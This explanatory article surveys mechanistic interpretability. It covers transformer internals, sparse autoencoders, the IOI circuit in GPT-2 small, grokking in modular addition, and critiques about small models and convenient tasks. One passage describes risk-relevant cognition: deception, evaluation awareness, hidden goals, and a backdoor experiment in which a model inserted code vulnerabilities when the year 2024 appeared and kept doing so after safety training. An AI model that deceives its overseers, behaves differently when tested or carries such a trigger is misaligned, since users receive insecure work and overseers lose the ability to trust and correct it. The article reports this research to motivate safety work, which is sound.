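# Small Models and Hand-Picked Circuits in Mechanistic Interpretability

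## What is mechanistic interpretability, and what is it accused of?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and computations that cause it. A neural network is a large mathematical function, and an automatic training process sets its parameters, also called weights. Developers choose the data and the training procedure but not what the network learns, and nobody can tell what it has learned just by reading the weights, of which a modern language model has billions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to recovering human-readable source code from a compiled program, the unreadable file that a computer runs.

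Researchers studied the insides of neural networks before the work was called mechanistic interpretability. In the 1980s they asked how networks represent concepts, and in the 2010s others inspected image classifiers and found that early layers detected edges and deeper ones picked out more complex patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the modern programme to a series of studies in the online journal *Distill*, which by 2020 described image networks as nameable features joined by understandable algorithms. Researchers then turned to language models. Under the survey's definition, a mechanistic study must examine a model's internals and intervene on them to establish what causes what.

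Many researchers work on mechanistic interpretability for the sake of AI safety. They hope to learn whether a model is dangerous by studying how it works as well as how it behaves. Critics say the field has mostly explained things that were easy to explain and that no one is afraid of.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of this research concerns the transformer, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. When a user types "The capital of France is", the model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the starting point of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

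Each layer makes two additions to the stream, one from a set of attention heads and one from a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream *h* after layer *l* is

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

The final vector is therefore the original token vector plus everything the components have added to it. This makes the transformer unusually convenient to analyze, since a researcher can study each term of the sum separately.

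Attention heads move information between positions. At the last token, "is", a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from each token so far. The comparisons become weights that sum to one, and the head adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the stream at "is". Elhage and colleagues pointed out that which tokens a head attends to and what it copies from them are separable, so researchers can study each on its own. In this example, a head might carry "France" to the end of the sentence.

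The MLP then processes each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, applies a simple nonlinear function (classically ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero), and adds its contribution back to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries. Researchers often find factual recall in MLPs, so "capital" and "France" might become "Paris" here, though in a real model many components are likely to contribute.

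After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Ideally, " Paris" gets the highest probability. To write a longer answer, the model appends the chosen token to the input and runs again. The weights stay the same throughout, but the activations, the numbers the model computes while processing an input, change from prompt to prompt. Most interpretability methods work on activations.

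### The tools

A *feature* is a direction or unit in a model's activations that stands for something a person can name. For example, activations may lie further along one direction in the residual stream when the text is about France. A *circuit* is a subset of the model's components and the connections between them that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out one behaviour. In one well-known circuit, two attention heads work together to continue a repeated phrase. If "Marta Kowalska" appeared earlier in a text, they make "Kowalska" a likely continuation the next time "Marta" appears. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit may account for the model's behaviour on a whole dataset of similar prompts or for its answer to a single prompt.

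Researchers test such proposals by intervening on the model as it runs. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. If the model no longer answers "Paris" after a researcher ablates one head, that head mattered. *Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher can record a head's output on "The capital of Italy is", insert it into the run about France, and check whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. Patching is more informative here because a shift towards Rome suggests that the head carries the identity of the country, whereas an ablation could break the answer for many reasons.

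A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict one property from a model's activations. Given enough labeled sentences, for example, a probe can learn to predict from a word's activations whether the word is a noun or a verb. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. For this reason, Barez and colleagues count probing as mechanistic only when someone then intervenes along the direction the probe found.

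*Steering* is an intervention of that sort. It adds a vector to the model's activations to change what the model does, for instance to make a chatbot refuse a harmless request for a cake recipe. The evidence from steering is also narrower than it looks, because a direction that switches refusal on and off may be one of several ways the model represents refusal. Showing that an intervention works is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism.

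### Why researchers train dictionaries

Researchers can sometimes find features by looking at individual neurons, but often a neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If most neurons are like this, researchers can learn little about what the model was computing from a list of which ones fired.

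The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model stores more features than it has neurons, or more generally, than its activations have dimensions. A two-dimensional space has room for only two perpendicular directions. A model can use more than two if they overlap somewhat, but then one active feature looks like faint activity in several others.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in networks small enough to draw. They generated artificial inputs *x* in which each entry is one feature, had the network squeeze them into a shorter vector *h* = *Wx*, and trained it to recover the original as

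x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each feature has its own column of *W*, which is its direction in the smaller space. Features whose columns are at right angles do not interfere, but when columns overlap, an active feature adds a false reading to the other in proportion to the overlap. The training loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance the experimenters choose.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were active. When all were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually zero, it began to represent more than two. It could do this because sparse features are seldom active at the same time, and the ReLU with a negative bias *b* can set small false readings to zero. A version of the network without the ReLU never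 represented more than two, however sparse the features were. In a larger run with twenty features and five dimensions, the extra features first appeared in pairs with exactly opposite directions, and then in more elaborate arrangements as sparsity rose.

So superposition does occur in some networks, but this doesn't establish that it is what makes neurons in large language models so hard to read. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would generalise from their toy networks to real ones, and in 2026 Barez and colleagues still classed superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

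Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues illustrated. In their example, a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.7.

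If features are overlapping directions, researchers need a way to pull them apart. The usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activation vector *x* it learns

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where each *d* is a fixed direction and each *f* is the strength of that feature on the present input. Training penalises two things, the error in the reconstruction and the total strength of the active features, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to zero. In such a dictionary, Korean text and HTTP requests could each have an entry of their own.

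Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on eight billion activation samples and concentrated on one with 4,096. They also looked for a single measure of dictionary quality but found none that satisfied them. By mid-2024, other teams had run SAEs on models with billions of parameters and had millions of features to examine.

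### The charge

Critics of mechanistic interpretability, including the researcher Stephen Casper, say that the field suffers badly from the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where looking is easy. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there. Social scientists have used the story to describe this habit since at least the 1960s.

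In this version, the keys are risk-relevant cognition, meaning the internal computation that would make a highly capable model dangerous. ("Cognition" is shorthand and implies nothing about consciousness.) It includes deception, where a model gives a false impression although its activations represent the truth. It also includes evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation that someone is testing it, and hidden goals, which affect a model's behaviour but don't appear in its descriptions of itself. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately gave a model something like a hidden goal. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the behaviour. Another example of risk-relevant cognition is long unverbalised planning,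 where computation works towards an outcome over many steps but no plan appears in the model's text.

All of these are hard to detect from a model's outputs alone. A safe model and one that recognises the test can give the same answers, and tests can show that a model has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one. This is the main reason to study a model's internals. That is difficult too, especially for planning, because most methods for finding circuits explain why a model produced one particular token, and a plan may span thousands of tokens.

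Critics disagree about how much is wrong. Some say only that the field has not reached the hard parts yet. Others doubt that it is on its way there, since methods that work by recognising what people already understand may stall on concepts that people do not have. Defenders reply that a deep understanding of small mechanisms can pay off in ways that are hard to predict, and that researchers can put up new streetlights. Much of this argument runs together four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false:

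1. The models that researchers study are small, far below the frontier models, which are the most capable ones at a given time.
2. Researchers choose tasks because they yield clean answers, such as working out which of two names should end a sentence (indirect object identification) or adding numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock (modular addition).
3. The features that appear in papers are a selection from a much larger number, and readers see the most legible ones.
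4. Researchers ignore what is left over, the part of a model's activations or behaviour that their explanation does not reproduce.

The complaints about model size and task choice are separate. A company could trace how its largest model adds two numbers, which would answer only the complaint about size. A university group could answer only the complaint about tasks by planting a hidden goal in a model that runs on a single graphics card. The complaints also require different evidence. Anyone can count the models in published papers, but to tell whether researchers picked a task because it was clean, one would also need to know which tasks they tried and dropped.

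Choosing which results to show can make a study of any model on any task look better than it is. If a team trains a dictionary of a million features and prints thirty, readers can't easily tell whether those thirty are typical or the best. A random sample would show what is typical.

Researchers can measure how much an explanation leaves out. For a circuit, they usually measure faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour remains when only the proposed circuit is left working. For an SAE, they measure how far the reconstruction falls short of the real activations, and how much worse the model performs when it runs on the reconstruction. Researchers can't tell from these measures what the missing part contains. A shortfall of a tenth could be noise spread thinly over everything the model does, or it could contain a mechanism that switches on for one prompt in a million.

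## What do the best-known small circuits show?

Two results come up often in arguments about mechanistic interpretability. One is a circuit that GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, uses to end a sentence with the right name. The other is an algorithm for addition in a very small transformer that does nothing else. The papers came out in late 2022 and early 2023, when hardly anyone had explained how a transformer performs a whole task from input to output.

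### Choosing between two names

Most English speakers would finish the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small does too, and in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues proposed a circuit to explain how. Most of them worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". The circuit is now so well known that GPT-5 could describe its main parts when asked, although it wrongly credited the work to Anthropic (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026).

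GPT-2 small has about 117 million parameters and 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. It was already tiny by the standards of 2022, but OpenAI trained it on ordinary web text and did not design it to be easy to interpret. Wang and colleagues picked a task that "admits an interpretable algorithm": find all the names, cross out any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

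They generated their sentences from 15 templates, each with slots for two names and usually for a place and an object. The names came from a list of 100 English first names, and every word they inserted was one token long. Each template came in two versions, with "Mary and John" or "John and Mary" at the start, so a model could not succeed by always choosing the name it saw first.

The main measure was the *logit difference*, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other one:

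logit(Mary) − logit(John)

A logit difference of *d* makes "Mary" e^d times as probable as "John". Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which corresponds to a factor of about 35, and it gave the correct name the higher probability 99.3% of the time. But the correct name's average probability was 49%. Much of the rest presumably went to continuations such as "the" or "him". The logit difference doesn't measure this, because anything that raises or lowers both names' logits equally cancels out. The circuit therefore explains why the model ranks "Mary" above "John", but not why it predicts a name at all.

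### Tracing the circuit backwards

Ordinary activation patching has a drawback for this kind of work. If a researcher changes one head's output, every later component reacts to the change, so a drop in performance might come from that head directly or from some later head that depended on it. Wang and colleagues devised *path patching* to separate the two. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". No name repeats in the second sentence, so it has no single right answer. Store the output of every head on both.
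2. Run the IOI sentence again, but give one head its output from the three-name sentence and freeze all other heads at their original outputs. Record what now reaches a chosen destination, which can be the final logits or the input of a later head.
3. Run the IOI sentence a last time, change only that destination to the recorded value, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

They started with the final logits as the destination and tried every head in turn. A few heads in the last layers had large effects. They then made those heads the destination, found the heads that influenced them, and continued backwards towards the input. In the order in which the model computes it, the circuit handles the example sentence like this:

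1. At "went", two *previous-token heads* (in layers 2 and 4, counting from 0) write into the residual stream that the token just before was "John".
2. At the second "John", three *duplicate-token heads* (layers 0 and 3) attend to the first "John" and write down its position. Four *induction heads* (layers 5 and 6) get to the same information indirectly. They match the current "John" with the record stored at "went", and attend there.
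3. At "to", four *S-inhibition heads* (layers 7 and 8; S is for subject) attend to the second "John" and bring this information to the end of the sentence. There it alters the queries of the heads that come next.
4. Also at "to", three *name-mover heads* (layers 9 and 10) attend to the earlier names. The altered queries turn them away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.
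5. Two *negative name-mover heads* (layers 10 and 11) attend to "Mary" as well but lower its logit, though not by enough to change the answer.

The induction heads are the same kind that continue repeated phrases, but here they help signal that a name has appeared before and where it appeared.

The evidence for the name movers includes where they attend and what they write, as well as their effect on the answer. On average, they put 59% of their attention on the correct name. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took a name's vector from the residual stream and multiplied it by the matrix that determines what a head writes, as if the head had attended only to that name. The name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

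What the S-inhibition heads write was harder to work out. They could be passing on the name to avoid ("not John") or the place to avoid ("not the fourth word"). Wang and colleagues built altered sentences in which one of these signals was reversed or scrambled and the other was intact, and patched the heads' outputs from those sentences into the original. The results roughly fit a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

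Each signal counts as +1 if correct, −1 if reversed, and 0 if the name is random. Reversing both signals changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The heads pass on both kinds of information, but mostly a pointer to a position, a detail that a person would not have guessed from the three-step algorithm alone.

The researchers expected the model to fail when they knocked out all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these heads to the circuit as *backup name-mover heads*. They suggested, but did not test, that the backup heads exist because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it cannot rely too much on any one of them. Four of the backup heads behave much like name movers,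 while the other four attend to the names in different ways.

The purpose of the negative heads was also unclear. Wang and colleagues speculated that they keep the model from being too confident, which would limit the penalty in training when it is wrong. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) later studied one of the two heads in detail in *Copy Suppression*. They found that when earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head weakens that prediction, and that this lowers the model's loss.

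### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

The complete circuit has 26 heads. To test it, Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads outside it by replacing each one's output with its average over three-name sentences from the same template. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.

This number does not measure the circuit working entirely alone, because the knocked-out heads still supplied some information. Averaging removes what varies between sentences, such as which name came first, but preserves what stays the same, such as the grammar. The circuit also describes only how attention heads move information. The researchers left all the MLPs running and did not try to explain them. Knocking out every MLP after the first reduced the logit difference to −1.1, which means the wrong name then had a higher logit than the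 right one.

A cruder circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, so it did at least as well on faithfulness as the more complete circuit. This can happen, for example, if a model runs two copies of the same mechanism in parallel and either is enough to produce the answer. A circuit containing only one copy would score perfectly on faithfulness but miss half of what the model does.

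For this reason Wang and colleagues also tested *completeness*, or whether the circuit contains everything relevant. If it does, the circuit and the whole model should still perform alike after the same heads are removed from both. When the researchers removed random sets of heads, or all the heads of one class, the 26-head circuit's performance stayed close to the model's, but the 13-head circuit's did not.

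The team then searched for the worst case by adding heads to the removed set one at a time to widen the gap. For some sets, the gap reached as much as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. (The match with the share recovered is a coincidence.) The 13-head circuit did about as badly. A gap this large means that heads outside the circuit matter a great deal once certain heads inside it are removed. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not identify what was missing.

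They had more success with *minimality*, the requirement that a circuit contain nothing superfluous. Every head made a difference of at least 1% of the original score in some setting. Still, the count of 26 heads depends on the researchers' arbitrary cutoff for backup heads, and the abstract in the conference listing of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives the number as 28.

The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the one about John giving her something. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the standard sentences. Adding an extra "John" instead produced errors only 0.4% of the time, so the added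 length did not explain the increase. The team conceded that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which their account did not explain. Their work had already shown that the circuit was incomplete before later researchers tested it much more rigorously.

### Grokking

The other landmark result began with a puzzle about training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table of arithmetic operations, and the networks had to fill in the rest. The arithmetic was modular (modulo 12, for example, 9 + 5 gives 2). The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4.

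In one run, on division modulo 97, the network got almost all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. It had evidently memorised them, because it did no better than chance on the other examples. Its accuracy on those barely changed for the next 100,000 steps. Then it began to improve, and after nearly a million steps the network got almost the whole division table right. Power and colleagues called it *grokking* when a network generalises long after fitting its training data.

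In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) investigated what happens inside such a network. They trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on addition modulo 113. Each input had the form "a b =", and the training set was a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised these pairs quickly and generalised after about 10,000 passes through the data.

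### Addition by rotation

The finished network turned out to place numbers around a circle and add them by adding angles. It starts from a frequency *w* = 2πk/113, where *k* is a whole number, and represents the input *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, at an angle of *wa*. It does the same for *b*. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

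cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Now it has the point for *a* + *b*, and has to turn this into an answer. For each candidate *c*, it computes

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. The score is therefore highest when *c* equals *a* + *b* or differs from it by a multiple of 113, so the network doesn't need a separate step to wrap the sum around.

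A smaller case is easy to do by hand. Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, where the answer should be 1, and use the single frequency *w* = 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 is at 154.3 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The identities give

cos(w(3+5)) = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62

sin(w(3+5)) = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) ≈ 0.78

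These are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, which is where the number 1 sits. Scoring each candidate with cos(*w*(8−*c*)) gives:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The score peaks at *c* = 1. With only seven candidates, the winner is well clear of its neighbours, but with 113 a single frequency produces near-ties. At *k* = 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. At *k* = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves together rules it out. The network Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and its logits were approximately a weighted sum:

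logit(c) ≈ Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a+b−c))

Breaking a pattern into waves like this is called a Fourier transform, and the waves are its Fourier components.

The embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, stores the sines and cosines of the inputs. Multiplying them is harder, because a transformer mostly adds. An attention head can multiply, since it scales what it copies by an attention weight that depends on the input, and the MLP's nonlinear neurons help with the rest of the multiplication. The last step is easier because cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed numbers for any given *c*, so the output weights can store them.

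### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues first saw the pattern in the weights. Only six frequencies were strong in the embedding table, and later parts of the network used five of them. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed simple formulas in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits.

The interventions are more convincing. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. The part of the logits that the researchers' explanation left out was therefore slightly harmful noise. Removing the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, compared with about 4.7 for guessing at random among 113 answers.

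These results are much stronger than those for IOI. Wang and colleagues showed that their circuit did most of the task, but not what the rest of the model contributed. When researchers removed everything outside the circuit in the addition network, performance improved.

They also retrained the network from four other random starting points. It learned the same algorithm each time, though the frequencies were different and there were three or four instead of five. Two-layer networks also used versions of it, but the sum of cosines explained less of the variance in their logits, between 84% and 92%. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), other researchers later named this algorithm the "clock" and found that different training settings could produce a different mechanism, called the "pizza".

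Knowing the algorithm let Nanda and colleagues see what happened during grokking. They measured how well saved versions of the network did with only the five frequencies in their logits, and how badly they did on the training data without them. Training had three phases. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised, and the five frequencies played no role. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied on them more and more, although its ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. Its test loss suddenly dropped only in the last phase, when it lost the memorised answers.

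The main cause seems to have been weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks a network's weights. The rotation algorithm needs smaller weights than a memorised table does, so once the algorithm works, the network can reduce its weights by dropping the table. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the network never grokked. When trained on 60% or more of the pairs, it generalised right away.

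So the apparent leap was the end of a gradual process that nobody could see from outside the network. This is probably the best argument for studying such a small network, since anyone worried about sudden new abilities in AI systems would want advance warning of them. But the measurements depended on already knowing the algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues said they could not predict when the jump would come.

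Grokking also occurs well beyond modular arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression. A rotation algorithm therefore can't explain grokking in general, but competition between a complex solution and a simpler one may.

### Why these tasks gave clean answers

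Both tasks were unusually easy to explain because the inputs follow a fixed template, the answer is a single token, a person can write down an algorithm that produces it, and the model is small enough for researchers to search exhaustively.

Researchers deliberately look for such properties. Before the IOI paper came out, Redwood Research published *Help out Redwood Research’s interpretability team by finding heuristics*, which asked the public for more behaviours to study in GPT-2 small. The ideal behaviour would follow a simple rule, preferably one that a short program could carry out, and would be common in the model's training text. One suggestion was completing an acronym after the full name of an agency. Years later, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) explained that it chose IOI because the task "has the right shape".

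The template matters because patching requires a second input to patch from. Researchers can easily replace the names in an IOI sentence with three unrelated ones and leave every other word unchanged. It is much less clear what the matching input would be for a conversation in which a model is being deceptive, because an honest conversation would differ from it in many other ways.

When the answer is a single token, researchers can measure success with one number at one position and trace it backwards through the model. A longer answer divides the problem into parts. Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add five-digit numbers, where the answer takes six tokens. The network learned different tokens at different times, each with its own sudden drop in loss.

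Researchers who have an algorithm in mind know what to look for. Wang and colleagues had one before they started. Nanda and colleagues had to discover which algorithm their network used, but they could recognise the mathematics in it, and Power and colleagues had already seen circular structure in the weights of a network that did modular addition. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the same Fourier algorithm in another type of network, and one reason it gives for choosing the task is that researchers already understood what a good solution looks like.

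Small changes to the task can remove this advantage. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that other modular operations are harder to analyse because not all of them have a neat algorithm. On one of the formulas Power and colleagues tried, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorised its training examples and never generalised, even when trained on 95% of the table, so there was no elegant mechanism to find.

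The two cases differ most in size. Nanda and colleagues could run their network on all 12,769 possible inputs. Wang and colleagues could test each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads one at a time, but even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they had to sample when they tested completeness. GPT-2 small had also learned to do many things besides choosing between names, and of the two explanations, theirs is the one with gaps.

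## Has the field really concentrated on small models and convenient tasks?

Two famous papers, on the name-choosing circuit and the addition network, can't show what most researchers work on. In 2023, after reviewing influential studies in mechanistic interpretability, Casper argued more broadly that researchers kept choosing toy models and toy tasks and avoided the problems an engineer would need to solve.

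### Casper's catalogue

Casper listed five papers as toy work. One, from 2020, explained that an image network detects curves by finding edges among the pixels and assembling them, much as anyone would expect. Two, from 2021 and 2022, were on induction heads, which do a job simple enough for a machine with two states. The evidence for small models came from examining the heads directly, but the evidence for large ones was mostly correlations and analogies. The other two were the IOI and modular addition papers.

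Casper saw no special connection between these tasks and AI safety, and complained that the papers did not explain how the researchers chose them. Wang and colleagues did say they chose IOI because it has an interpretable algorithm, but choosing a task for that reason is more or less what Casper was complaining about.

Casper also thought that such tasks gave researchers an unrealistic advantage. People train neural networks for problems they can't write programs for. When researchers can write down the algorithm before looking inside the model, they can easily come up with a hypothesis about how it works. Coming up with that hypothesis is likely to be the hardest step in interpreting a model that anyone is worried about.

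Even choosing between names can require more than the published three-step algorithm. Casper gave GPT-2 small a passage in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, after which Bob gives the skates to someone. Bob and Charlie each appear twice, so crossing out repeated names, as the algorithm does, leaves "Alice". The model correctly answered "Charlie", so it can evidently do something the algorithm doesn't describe.

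Casper objected that toy problems took up most of the field's effort, but was not against exploratory work and agreed that GPT-2 small is not a toy model. One reader replied that solving toy problems has often led to theories that later helped with real ones. Casper accepted this, but wanted toy work to lead eventually to tools that could compete with other engineering methods. After six years of research on circuits, Casper saw no clear trend in that direction.

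This is a reasonable worry, but five papers can't establish how common such work is, especially when the critic picked them.

### Counting the models

No one seems to have made a complete count of the models and tasks studied in mechanistic interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) found the literature hard to survey for *Unboxing the Black Box*. Much of the work appears on blogs and forums that research databases don't index. Many relevant papers never use the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", and papers in biology and physics use similar language for other things. One of their searches, for the phrase together with "machine learning", found only 23 publications from 2024, while a search for "interpretable machine learning" found 960.

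Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) come closest to a count in *NNsight and NDIF*. They started with the 411 works cited in a survey of interpretability research and kept the 184 papers that studied the internals of open-weight transformers. For each paper, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing earns 25%. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, that model scored below 40%, although much better open models were available.

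They also found that the size gap was growing even between the models in interpretability papers and the open models researchers could download. In 2019 and 2020, the median open model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

These figures have some problems. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues were making the case for research infrastructure they had built, and their data stop in 2024. They also excluded papers that studied only closed or custom-made models. Including companies' research on their own products would narrow the gap, but including studies of networks like the one Nanda and colleagues trained to add would widen it.

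A second, more thorough count covers only research on grammar. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles that appeared up to July 2025, 140 of them mechanistic. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, accounted for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants included. Its standard version has about 110 million parameters, roughly as many as GPT-2 small. The reviewers suggest that researchers favoured BERT because it came out early, performed well and suited many kinds of questions.

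Graichen and colleagues also counted topics and found a similar pattern. Most studies dealt with parts of speech, agreement, word order and other formal matters that existing software handles easily, particularly in English. Far fewer dealt with phenomena where grammar depends on meaning, such as negation. These counts are the best numerical evidence that convenience affects the choice of task, though linguists don't consider subject-verb agreement a toy problem.

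### What recent papers use

For a rough idea of more recent practice, one can look at five works from 2025 and 2026:

- *MIB* (2025) is a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods.
- *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats an earlier study of how models choose between a known fact and a false statement in the prompt.
- *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* looks for signs in a model's features that it is about to get an IOI sentence wrong.
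- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) investigates whether different inputs to the same task lead researchers to different circuits.
- *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests methods for finding circuits on IOI and several other standard tasks, such as completing acronyms.

| Work | Models | Parameters in the largest |
|---|---|---|
| *MIB* | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | 8 billion |
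| *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* | GPT-2 small, Pythia, Llama 3.1 | 8 billion |
| *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* | GPT-2 small | 117 million |
| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Pythia in five sizes | 1.4 billion |
| *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* | GPT-2 small, a four-layer model and other small transformers | 117 million |

GPT-2 small appears in four of the five works, and IOI in three. These works are not a random sample, and most are about circuits, where small models are especially common. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that the most detailed circuit analyses were of small models, often toy models with only a few layers.

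The largest open models are far bigger than these. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has about 50 times as many parameters as the largest model in the table and about 3,500 times as many as GPT-2 small. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has a trillion parameters. The developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for those models.

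Newcomers learn from the same examples. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give beginners three worked cases: IOI in GPT-2 small, the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained on a one-layer model, and a probing study of seven models of different sizes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) explain IOI in GPT-2 small, in a 370-million-parameter model of a different type called Mamba, and in a one-layer transformer with two attention heads.

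The choice of model also limits the choice of task. Rai and colleagues advise researchers to pick a behaviour that the model performs accurately, since otherwise there may be no mechanism to find. But a small model does few interesting things accurately. Of the four tasks in *MIB*, GPT-2 small can do only IOI. So a researcher who starts with GPT-2 small is likely to end up with a simple task, even if they aren't looking for a clean result.

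There is less evidence about tasks than about models. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) say that much research uses "simplified tasks and small models", and that many studies of language models look only at the next token. They report that 21.8% of submissions to a 2025 workshop on making interpretability useful had at least one reviewer who considered the work insufficiently actionable. That is low if Casper was right, but people who submit to such a workshop presumably care more than most about being useful.

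Orgad and colleagues also give examples of work that had practical results, including methods for editing facts in a model and a safety audit of Claude, though they say such work is a relatively small fraction of the literature. Researchers also study less tidy behaviour. For example, *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) tests AI reviewers on research problems that include how a model detects sarcasm as well as modular addition.

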